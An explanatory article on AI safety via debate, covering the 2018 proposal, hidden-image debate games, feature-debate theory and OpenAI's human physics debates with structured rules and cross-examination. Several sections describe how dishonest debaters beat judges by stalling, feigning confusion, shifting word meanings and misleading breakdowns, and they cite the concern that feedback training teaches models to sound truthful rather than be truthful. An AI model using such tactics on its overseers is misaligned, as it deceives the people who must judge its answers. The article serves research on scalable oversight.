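# Testing AI debate with human judges and in restricted dialogue tasks

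## What a debate experiment tests and how one is set up

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer alone. Two systems argue for different answers, a person who knows less than they do picks a winner, and developers train the systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Whether it works depends partly on how people judge arguments, which researchers have been testing since then.

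The proposal responds to a problem with how developers already train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works for tasks that people can judge even if they could not perform them, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but it fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach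 to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and people widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help with it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

Debate turns the help into a contest. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may give the same one).
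3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge can simply be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by replying that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but loses it when Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer and the price of flights, never come up. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway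 through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows one line of argument out of a huge number, and the judge can learn from it only because a strong debater would have taken a different line if it led to a win.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, should push both debaters towards honesty. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

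Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a reason to think a weak judge could be enough. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, it can solve the problems in the class P on its own. With a single helper who gives it solutions to check, it can solve the problems in NP. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can solve those in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For example, if the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number, Alice gives a total and a figure for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits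 it again, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since proved that the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. But the 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a limited judge who never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Later theory has not removed the difficulty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a verdict on any question, and so assumes what an experiment has to measure. Real people misread, get tired and hold on to what they already believe. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that people can fail at a check that a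 computer would do easily and without error.

Irving and colleagues therefore closed with a list of experiments they wanted to see. They had tested debate only in small games about hidden images. "We want to test debate in the natural language setting with real humans," they wrote. In case unrestricted dialogue proved too difficult, they also suggested "narrower dialog environments that capture more of the flavor of debate" and that machine learning could handle at the time.

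### People in place of machines

In 2018 no model could argue well enough for a serious debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, rather than waiting for better models. The experiment is then social science and needs no machine learning. It isolates the judge, the part of the proposal that better models will not fix.

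Irving and Askell guessed that debate works as an amplifier. It would improve on the unaided opinion of judges above some threshold of ability and lead judges below it to worse verdicts. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once the bias is exposed would do better with debate, because the honest debater has an incentive to expose it. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would do worse, because the debater who panders to it wins. Irving and Askell called this model an intuition and listed ways it could fail. The region between judges who are helped and judges who are harmed might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. If the threshold does vary that much, a good result with one group of judges on one kind of question would be weak evidence about other judges or other kinds of question.

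They also set out requirements for the task. The experimenters have to know the correct answer independently of the debate so that they can score the judges. Debate is eventually meant for questions with no answer key, so experimenters must also argue that their results apply there. The wrong answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins just because the other answer is easy to reject. A full proof should not fit within the length limit, since one debater could then write it out and ignore the opponent. The judge also needs some way to check what the debaters say, so two people who have watched a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who has not seen it.

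The hardest requirement is a capable dishonest debater. If honest debaters win nine times in ten against people who lie badly, we learn little about debate. Few experts have practice in building a coherent false account, because they spend their careers explaining what they think is true, and other people lie poorly because they dislike it. A trained AI system might have neither handicap. Experimenters therefore need to test judges against the best available lie, which means training or selecting the debaters first. Language models, which are the debaters in most recent work, pose a similar problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried that models tuned to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a general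 stance. A loss for the honest debater is also hard to interpret, because that debater may just have argued badly.

### The main design choices

Every debate experiment has to give the debaters an advantage over the judge, either through an information gap or an expertise gap. In an information gap, the debaters see material, such as a story or an image, that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In an expertise gap, the judge may see everything but lacks the skill or knowledge to work out the answer. Michael and colleagues used an information gap, with questions about fictional stories that the judges had not read, so almost nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge. Carro and colleagues used an expertise gap. Their topics were ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, and they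 hid no text from the judges.

An information gap is much easier to control than an expertise gap, but it tests less. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object that future systems will probably reason better than people as well as having read more, and that withholding a text from the judge imitates only the difference in reading. An expertise gap is closer to the real problem but harder to work with, because judges arrive with some knowledge and some false beliefs that the experimenters must measure, and the size of the gap is hard to determine.

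Experiments also differ in how much they restrict the debaters' language. In a free-text debate, the debaters write whatever they like within a length limit, while the rules of a structured debate fix what each statement must be, such as a claim, an objection or a quotation. Many designs mix the two. Michael and colleagues let debaters write free prose but also insert passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine, so that the judge had some evidence the debaters could not have made up.

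In the original game, both debaters pick their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the sides, because people who could choose might all tell the truth and leave nothing to test. In some later studies, though, the proposer chooses its own answer.

In the first informal trials, it mattered whether the judge could ask questions. Irving and Askell describe debates on theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, who had misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never learned of it. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, a judge asked questions throughout. That judge and the others who later read the transcript all identified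 the honest debater. Two debates on different questions can't establish how often judges choose correctly in either format, but they explain why later designers often let the judge speak. However, live exchanges can also reveal the dishonest debater for reasons that would not apply to a machine. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were submitted. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, avoided live exchange by having judges read a finished six-turn debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The judges could not ask questions.

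### Scoring the judges

Debate experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Many studies also record the judges' confidence, which lets researchers check calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct. A judge who always reports 50 per cent confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but not accurate. Still, developers could use a well-calibrated judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

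Judges need a reason to report their confidence honestly. Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally puts on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The second term discourages dragging things out until the debaters have revealed the whole story. The first rewards candour. A judge who has an 80 per cent chance of being right and says so will average about −0.72 before the length penalty; the same judge claiming 99 per cent will average about −1.34, because the rare confident mistakes cost so much.

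To tell whether a debate helped, researchers need to compare the judges' accuracy with what it would have been otherwise. Judges can answer with no help, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where each judge answered before and after the debate and the first answer served as the baseline. Judges can also read one explanation with no reply to it, which shows whether the opponent adds anything. If the debate is about a text hidden from the judges, a further comparison is to let judges read all of it, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.

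The most common comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge questions a single adviser, who must defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive source that the judge has no reason to trust, and they doubled the adviser's length limit so the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) computed a judge's consultancy score as the simple average of accuracy with a truthful adviser and accuracy with an untruthful one. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate because the adviser is wrong so often. They think the evidence would be stronger if judges were clearly more accurate with debate than working alone, or nearly as accurate as a judge who has read the full text.

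The same accuracy after debate can be a success or a failure, depending on how well judges do without it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that judges reach 70 per cent accuracy after debates about a hidden story. Without help they are guessing, at 50 per cent, and with the whole story in front of them they reach 90 per cent, so debate has closed half the gap. If judges in a second experiment also reach 70 per cent, on science questions, but scored 75 per cent before hearing any debate, the debates made them less accurate.

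Consultancy can hide that harm. Suppose the judges in the second experiment accept the adviser's answer 85 per cent of the time when it is right and 65 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is then 85 per cent when the adviser is right and 35 per cent when the adviser is wrong, an average of 60. Debate appears better by ten points, even though the judges would have done better still with no help. This average also depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. If the adviser were right on nine questions out of ten, equally gullible judges would score 80, ten points above debate.

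Sample size also matters. With 100 independent judgments in each condition, a gap between 60 and 70 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. That gap would pass the usual five per cent test with roughly 175 judgments per condition. Irving and Askell hoped to learn whether one form of debate reliably beats another, rather than exactly how accurate debate is, and they thought the comparison was more likely to hold for future systems.

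## Debates about hidden images: handwritten digits, cats and dogs

The first narrow task used no language. Irving and colleagues showed two debating programs, but not the judge, a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each program named a digit, and then they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four in total or six in a longer version. They could reveal only nonzero pixels, which are those the pen stroke covers. The programs couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The hidden picture creates the information gap between the debaters and the judge, and each pixel stands in for one statement in an argument.

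### Two programs and a digit

The judge was a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It scored each of the ten digits, and the top-scoring digit was correct for 59.4 per cent of images when the judge was given six random pixels and 48.2 per cent when it was given four. Blind guessing would be correct about 10 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues then kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have meant giving it the correct answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

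One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The program whose digit scored higher at the end won. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the hidden digit is a 5. Alice, the dishonest debater, says it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would also fit a 6. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s are empty. After six pixels, the judge correctly picks 5.

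Nobody trained the debaters. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out the rest of a game many times in simulation and keeps track of which moves turn out well. An image with 150 nonzero pixels allows about ten trillion different six-pixel games, so trying them all was out of the question. The search ran 10,000 simulated games, or rollouts, before every move, and passed the pixels at the end of each one to the judge to see who would have won. Within a rollout it favoured pixels that had done well so far, with a bonus for those it had neglected. For pixel *a* in position *s*, the bonus was

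*P* √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)),

where *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search had already tried that pixel there, the sum is the number of tries for all pixels from that position, and *P* is one divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The debater then revealed the pixel that the search had tried most often. Since the search consulted the same judge that would decide the game, on the same image, the debaters never had to generalise from past games. Irving and colleagues treated this as the limit that trained debaters might approach.

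The table gives the percentage of test images on which the honest debater won.

| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Average | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Irving and colleagues suggest this is because a picture usually contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. Three pixels chosen by an honest debater and three by a dishonest one can therefore help the judge more than six random pixels.

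Much of the improvement came from precommitment, a rule that makes a debater state an answer at the start and keep to it. Without the rule, the dishonest debater did not name a digit, the judge picked whichever of the ten digits it scored highest, and the dishonest debater won if that digit was wrong. The gain over random pixels shrank to 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 points with four. When the honest debater also had to move first in the four-pixel game, it won 51.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than random pixels.

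A dishonest debater is harder to beat if it can change which digit it claims the image shows, because the honest debater then has to rule out nine wrong digits with two or three pixels. The dishonest debater can start with a pixel that fits several digits, wait to see which of them the honest debater rules out, and steer the judge towards one of the rest. If the image shows a 5 and the dishonest debater has committed to a 6, the honest debater can choose every pixel from the places where the two digits differ.

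Under precommitment, Irving and colleagues used a scoring rule that favoured the dishonest debater. They played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image and counted the image as a win for the dishonest debater if any lie succeeded. Because the search is partly random, playing nine games also gave that debater nine chances to win by luck, so the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's results fall only slightly, to 87.7 and 83.8 per cent.

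In the debates, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. A 5 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space where the 8 would close its loops, and the honest debater had no way to show empty space. If they are right, the remaining errors come partly from this rule, and a different rule might remove them.

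The experiment shows that a contest over true but selected evidence can favour the honest side even when the judge is weak and both sides search hard for a win. It can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent, because Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. They didn't test the equivalent of consultancy, in which a single program would choose all the pixels to support its own answer. The judge was a classifier, so the experiment also doesn't show whether debate would help human judges.

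### A cat or a dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people can play a richer version of the game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the human judge can't see, and one of them has to argue for the wrong animal. They talk to the judge in ordinary language and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Anything they say may be false, but each debater may reveal one pixel per debate, which the website guarantees is genuine.

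In Irving and colleagues' example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to deny that it is an eye, but denying that it is green would be risky, since Alice could reveal the pixel. So he accepts the colour but says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The two stories then imply different colours at a particular place. Bob can either contradict Alice about the colour there or invent another explanation, which will have consequences of its own. Eventually he runs out of plausible explanations and the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win the debate.

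Each debater can reveal only one pixel but can convey far more by describing the picture. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green when it is really brown. Bob can see that she is lying, and he can win by revealing that pixel. He has no reason to save his reveal for later, because catching her in a lie already decides the debate. If he doesn't reveal the pixel, he is in effect admitting that it is green. The judge can therefore accept any description of a pixel that the other side could have refuted and didn't. Irving and colleagues concluded that the one-pixel limit hardly matters, and that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

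The argument is sound for colours, but it doesn't extend directly to what the colours mean. In the case of Bob's blade of grass, revealing the green pixel would not have settled whether it belonged to an eye. Alice also had to point out what grass would look like, and the judge had to see why her point followed. A judge who didn't might reasonably have thought that Alice and Bob were level.

Irving and colleagues played the game only informally. They found it "extremely difficult to lie" if the debaters knew how to play, and reported that the honest debater usually won. They did not report how many games they played or how often the judge was right, so accuracy can't be compared with the digit experiments. They also had to help the dishonest debater. Making up a detailed false picture on the spot is hard work, so they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Some of the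 honest debater's advantage may have come from the effort of lying.

Both games keep the central parts of debate. The two sides make incompatible claims, the judge cannot see enough to decide alone, and there is a small amount of evidence that no one can fake. But the games leave out most of what makes real disagreements hard. Whether a clear photograph shows a cat or a dog has one right answer, which both debaters know, and the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. The digit game also leaves out reasoning, since neither program can explain why a pixel matters and the judge could not follow the explanation.

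Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept that debate works for images of cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggested an experiment that would take a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased and measure whether the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three.

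### Feature debates

The digit game also led to a mathematical model. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, described the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Each question is about the value of some function of those features. In a feature debate, each debater gives an answer and then reveals one feature per turn for *N* turns, as the programs did with pixels. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature revealed, but has the patience for only 2*N* features. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

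Debate works if the answer depends on at most *N* features, since either debater can reveal all of them without the other's cooperation. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the answer is yes only if several features all have the value 1.

In a version with four switches, each equally likely to be on or off, the question is whether all four are on. They are, so the honest debater says yes and the dishonest debater says no. Each has two turns. The judge starts with a probability of 1/16 that the answer is yes. The honest debater shows that the first switch is on, which raises the probability to 1/8. The dishonest debater reveals a feature unrelated to the switches, which leaves it unchanged. The honest debater shows that the second switch is on, which raises it to 1/4. The dishonest debater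 reveals another irrelevant feature, and the debate ends. The judge thinks no is three times as likely as yes and picks the dishonest debater, although every statement in the debate was true.

A shrewder judge would have asked why the dishonest debater wasted both turns, since revealing any switch that was off would have won the debate immediately. The failure to do so is strong evidence that all four are on, just as Bob's decision not to reveal a pixel is evidence that Alice described a colour correctly. Kovařík and Carey's judge cannot draw this inference because it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. The classifier in the digit game had a similar weakness because it was trained only on random pixels. People can think about why an opponent stayed silent, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do so reliably.

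Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways for a debate to fail. In one, the judge's opinion stays unstable to the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off gives each answer a 50 per cent chance until the last switch is known. If switches are usually off, the judge is in a worse position, because each switch that turns out to be on makes the judge confident that there will be no more, and the next one that is on reverses the verdict.

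The other failure is stalling, in which a dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. In a debate about whether a delivery will arrive on time, for example, one side might reveal that a bridge on the route is closed, and the other would have to answer that a temporary bridge has opened beside it. The two facts cancel out, but the honest debater has lost a turn needed for something else. Kovařík and Carey also construct cases in which explaining away one such problem takes several turns, so a dishonest debater with enough such problems can use up the judge's patience.

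They suggest checking whether reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes the outcome. If it changes a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. The digit results fit this. Moving second helps in that game because the second player can follow any plan open to the first and ignore the first player's move. Without precommitment, the honest debater did 17.4 points better moving second than first with four pixels, and 14.1 points better with six. With precommitment, which made the judge much more accurate, the difference was about three points in both games.

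Debate does better in the model when the features are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each piece shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer) by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Both debaters present their strongest evidence, so the order of speaking no longer matters. The judge's error depends on the evidence that neither had time to present. If that evidence favours both sides about equally, the verdict is nearly correct no matter how much was left out.

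Feature debates leave out the broad claims that made the cat and dog game work. Kovařík and Carey give an example like the one about the cat's eye, in which one debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters continue until one of them contradicts an earlier claim or makes a claim the judge can check by inspecting one pixel. Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims like these are probably critical to debate, because they save time and penalize inconsistency. They would help the honest debater in the example with the switches, who could say at the start that all four are on and challenge the opponent to name one that is off. The judge would then need to check only that switch.

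### Image debates since 2018

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, remarked that the digit game had proved hard to extend to natural images, and used debate to explain an image classifier's decisions. Two artificial players argue about why the classifier labelled a picture as a cat. In their illustration, one points to the ears and then the eyes, and the other to the fur and then the forehead and nose, which could belong to a dog. The explanation should match the classifier's reasoning even where the classifier is wrong about the picture. Instead of asking a judge for a verdict, they used automatic measures, such as how faithful the explanation is to the classifier. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, let the players disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a label,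 and again scored the results automatically.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) came closer to the original proposal. The debaters were four models that can process both pictures and text, and the judge was a language model that could not see the picture. Each debate paired two models that had given different answers to a question, so each could defend its own answer. The weakest debater was right on 30.7 per cent of its disputed questions. The judge was right on 46.5 per cent after questioning one model at a time and on 59.3 per cent after a debate. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0, 59.9 and 60.5 per cent.

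The large gain for the weakest model is less impressive than it looks, because its opponent was usually better and the judge could improve a great deal just by siding with the opponent. For the strongest model, debate beat questioning one model by only 0.6 points. Adhikari and Lapata's game also has no equivalent of the guaranteed pixel. The judge relied on the debaters' descriptions of the picture and could not check them independently.

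None of these three studies used human judges, and Carro and colleagues' October 2026 review of earlier debate experiments lists no image debate that did. Irving and colleagues left a formal trial of the cat and dog game to future work, and it does not seem to have taken place. They also suggested a version with a hidden Wikipedia page, from which each debater could reveal a single word. This version is closer than the image game to the hidden stories and verified quotations that Michael and colleagues later used with human judges.

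## Physics questions argued by human experts at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters and judges, as Irving and Askell had proposed. The questions took some understanding to answer, unlike the image games, in which both debaters could see the truth at a glance. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist when you know no physics. Paying for answers that look good to you encourages lazy and incorrect ones. The team wanted rules under which hiring a second physicist to argue the other side would make honest answers pay better. They expected that if they couldn't find such rules for human experts, training AI systems with superhuman knowledge would be difficult too.

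The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, which exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The bubble weighs almost nothing, so it makes no difference. But a judge who only half understands floating can easily be persuaded that the escaping air must change the level.

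The debaters understand the physics in these puzzles better than the judge does. The team had also tried questions about a text hidden from the judge, the format that Michael and colleagues later used with stories. The team preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as people supervising advanced AI systems will have to.

### Choosing the questions and the judges

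Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive, intelligent judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right. The experimenters had to understand each question well enough to tell which claims in a debate were false. They also wanted questions that no simple argument could settle immediately and that involved little formal mathematics, because they were already fairly confident that debate would work in that area.

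The debaters also had to know the answer because they understood the problem. A question about slinky springs failed this requirement because videos show clearly what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. Finally, anyone who understands the question should see that it has one right answer. Several promising puzzles turned out to be underspecified, which the team noticed only when they tried to argue for the wrong answer and found it quite reasonable.

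The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They had first planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would take turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and a large number of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong.

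The workers tended to rush, even when the team screened them for ability. So the team switched to better judges, who could also talk to the debaters. These judges were capable and motivated and took about an hour, but Barnes and colleagues still found the results unreliable.

That failure changed what the team wanted to measure. In theory, the honest debater has a systematic advantage because it can direct the judge to the flaw in the other side's argument. If the advantage is real, judges should be right nearly every time, so a few debates are enough to show that something is wrong. Comparisons with a baseline take much longer, and a small improvement would not show that honesty is the best strategy. The team therefore worked mostly among themselves. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again.

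Testing rules this way exposes their faults quickly, but it gives a poor estimate of how well debate works because the people designing the rules also took part in the debates. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done.

The team later returned to online judges with a stricter test. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, describe accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The test selected judges who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard. Another person, who knew no more physics than the judges and did not see the debate, settled disputes over what a puzzle's wording meant. This kept the debaters from turning the debate into an argument about definitions.

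### How the dishonest debater escaped

In the free-text debates, the honest debater often couldn't get the dishonest debater to address a flaw. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same after an iceberg melted if its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The dishonest debater then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

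According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to take control of the debate. The judge now had two unanswered questions to keep track of. Many debates went this way, with each side repeating the most persuasive part of its case instead of narrowing the disagreement.

Barnes explained to Filan that more careful reading would not have solved the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know which mistake is real, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

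The dishonest debater also often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. This could win the debate if the honest debater spent all of it attacking the breakdown, because the judge then never heard a proper case for the right answer.

### The rules of structured debate

The team replaced free text with a structured debate in which both sides write at the same time, so neither gains from going first or last. Each debater gives an argument of two to four claims without seeing the other's, then writes objections to the other's argument. The argument and the objections are each limited to 250 characters. Because both debaters have to build a case and attack one, neither can frame the debate alone.

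The rules then narrow the debate to one disputed claim to stop debaters from changing the subject. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, where both sides again make arguments and objections. This repeats until they reach the round limit or have nothing left to dispute, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. A judge who can't compare two accounts of floating ice may be able to decide one small claim about it. Other experiments apply the same idea to trees of claims about film reviews.

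Barnes and colleagues instructed the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest. A debater caught in a clear lie therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. The assumption may be false while AI debaters are still learning, but the team argued that this doesn't matter if honest play beats every dishonest strategy. They also worried that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty would give a model little reason to become slightly more honest.

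The worked example is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four. In the next round, the dishonest debater says that two primes lie between 5 and 10. The honest debater says there is only one, and the judge can check this by counting.

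But the answer depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the claim of two primes is true, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, once here and once among the primes up to 5. If it doesn't, no prime is counted twice, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range. The dishonest debater can avoid losing by using whichever meaning answers the objection.

Dishonest debaters often switched between meanings of a term in the physics debates, because 250 characters leave little room for precise definitions. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means just the ice, the displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the water level depends on the total volume of ice and trapped air below the surface,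 which stays the same. The dishonest debater could mean just the ice when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, then include the air again when the honest debater challenged the conclusion that water spills over. Pointing out this switch took up much of the honest debater's space, and judges didn't reliably follow the explanation.

The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. A copy made just after the debater wrote a statement serves the same purpose, because it doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack and so can't adjust its answer. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. A debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the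 judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens out of the judge's sight, so it doesn't take up the judge's time.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy of the other debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilled water. If the copy says it includes the air, they can attack the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction, and if a copy won't answer, they can use that as evidence of evasion.

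Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Debaters with unlimited computing power can use it to convince a limited judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

Nobody can copy a person, however, so the human debates could only imitate the rule. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the earlier statement and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer for the debater, but Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried a version with teams when they wrote up the 2019 work. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples,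 but did not report a comparison of debates with and without it.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added more rules, including one for arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together. Under this rule, debaters can choose in every round to argue about whether the claims together support the answer. Without this option, an honest debater would have to challenge a single claim, even though each one is true.

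Another rule requires debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. When this choice was assigned at random, the dishonest debater could return to the same pointless question every time it chose, so the debate would never reach a claim that the judge could settle. Such debates end in draws, and a method that keeps producing draws can't be used for training. Under the new rule, the debate ends if neither debater will give up points, and if both will, one is picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them all by exposing it, but a dishonest debater facing a sound argument will never find a mistake and so only loses points.

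The last additions deal with uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the debater who gave the truth the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, as Michael and colleagues later scored judges. Exaggerating then gains the dishonest debater about 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses them about 7.6 bits when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

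Debaters can also make one probability depend on another. An honest debater may know that at least one of two claims is false, but not which one. Giving each a 50 per cent chance of being true would suggest that both might be true. The debater can instead say that the first has a 50 per cent chance, and that if it is true, the second has none.

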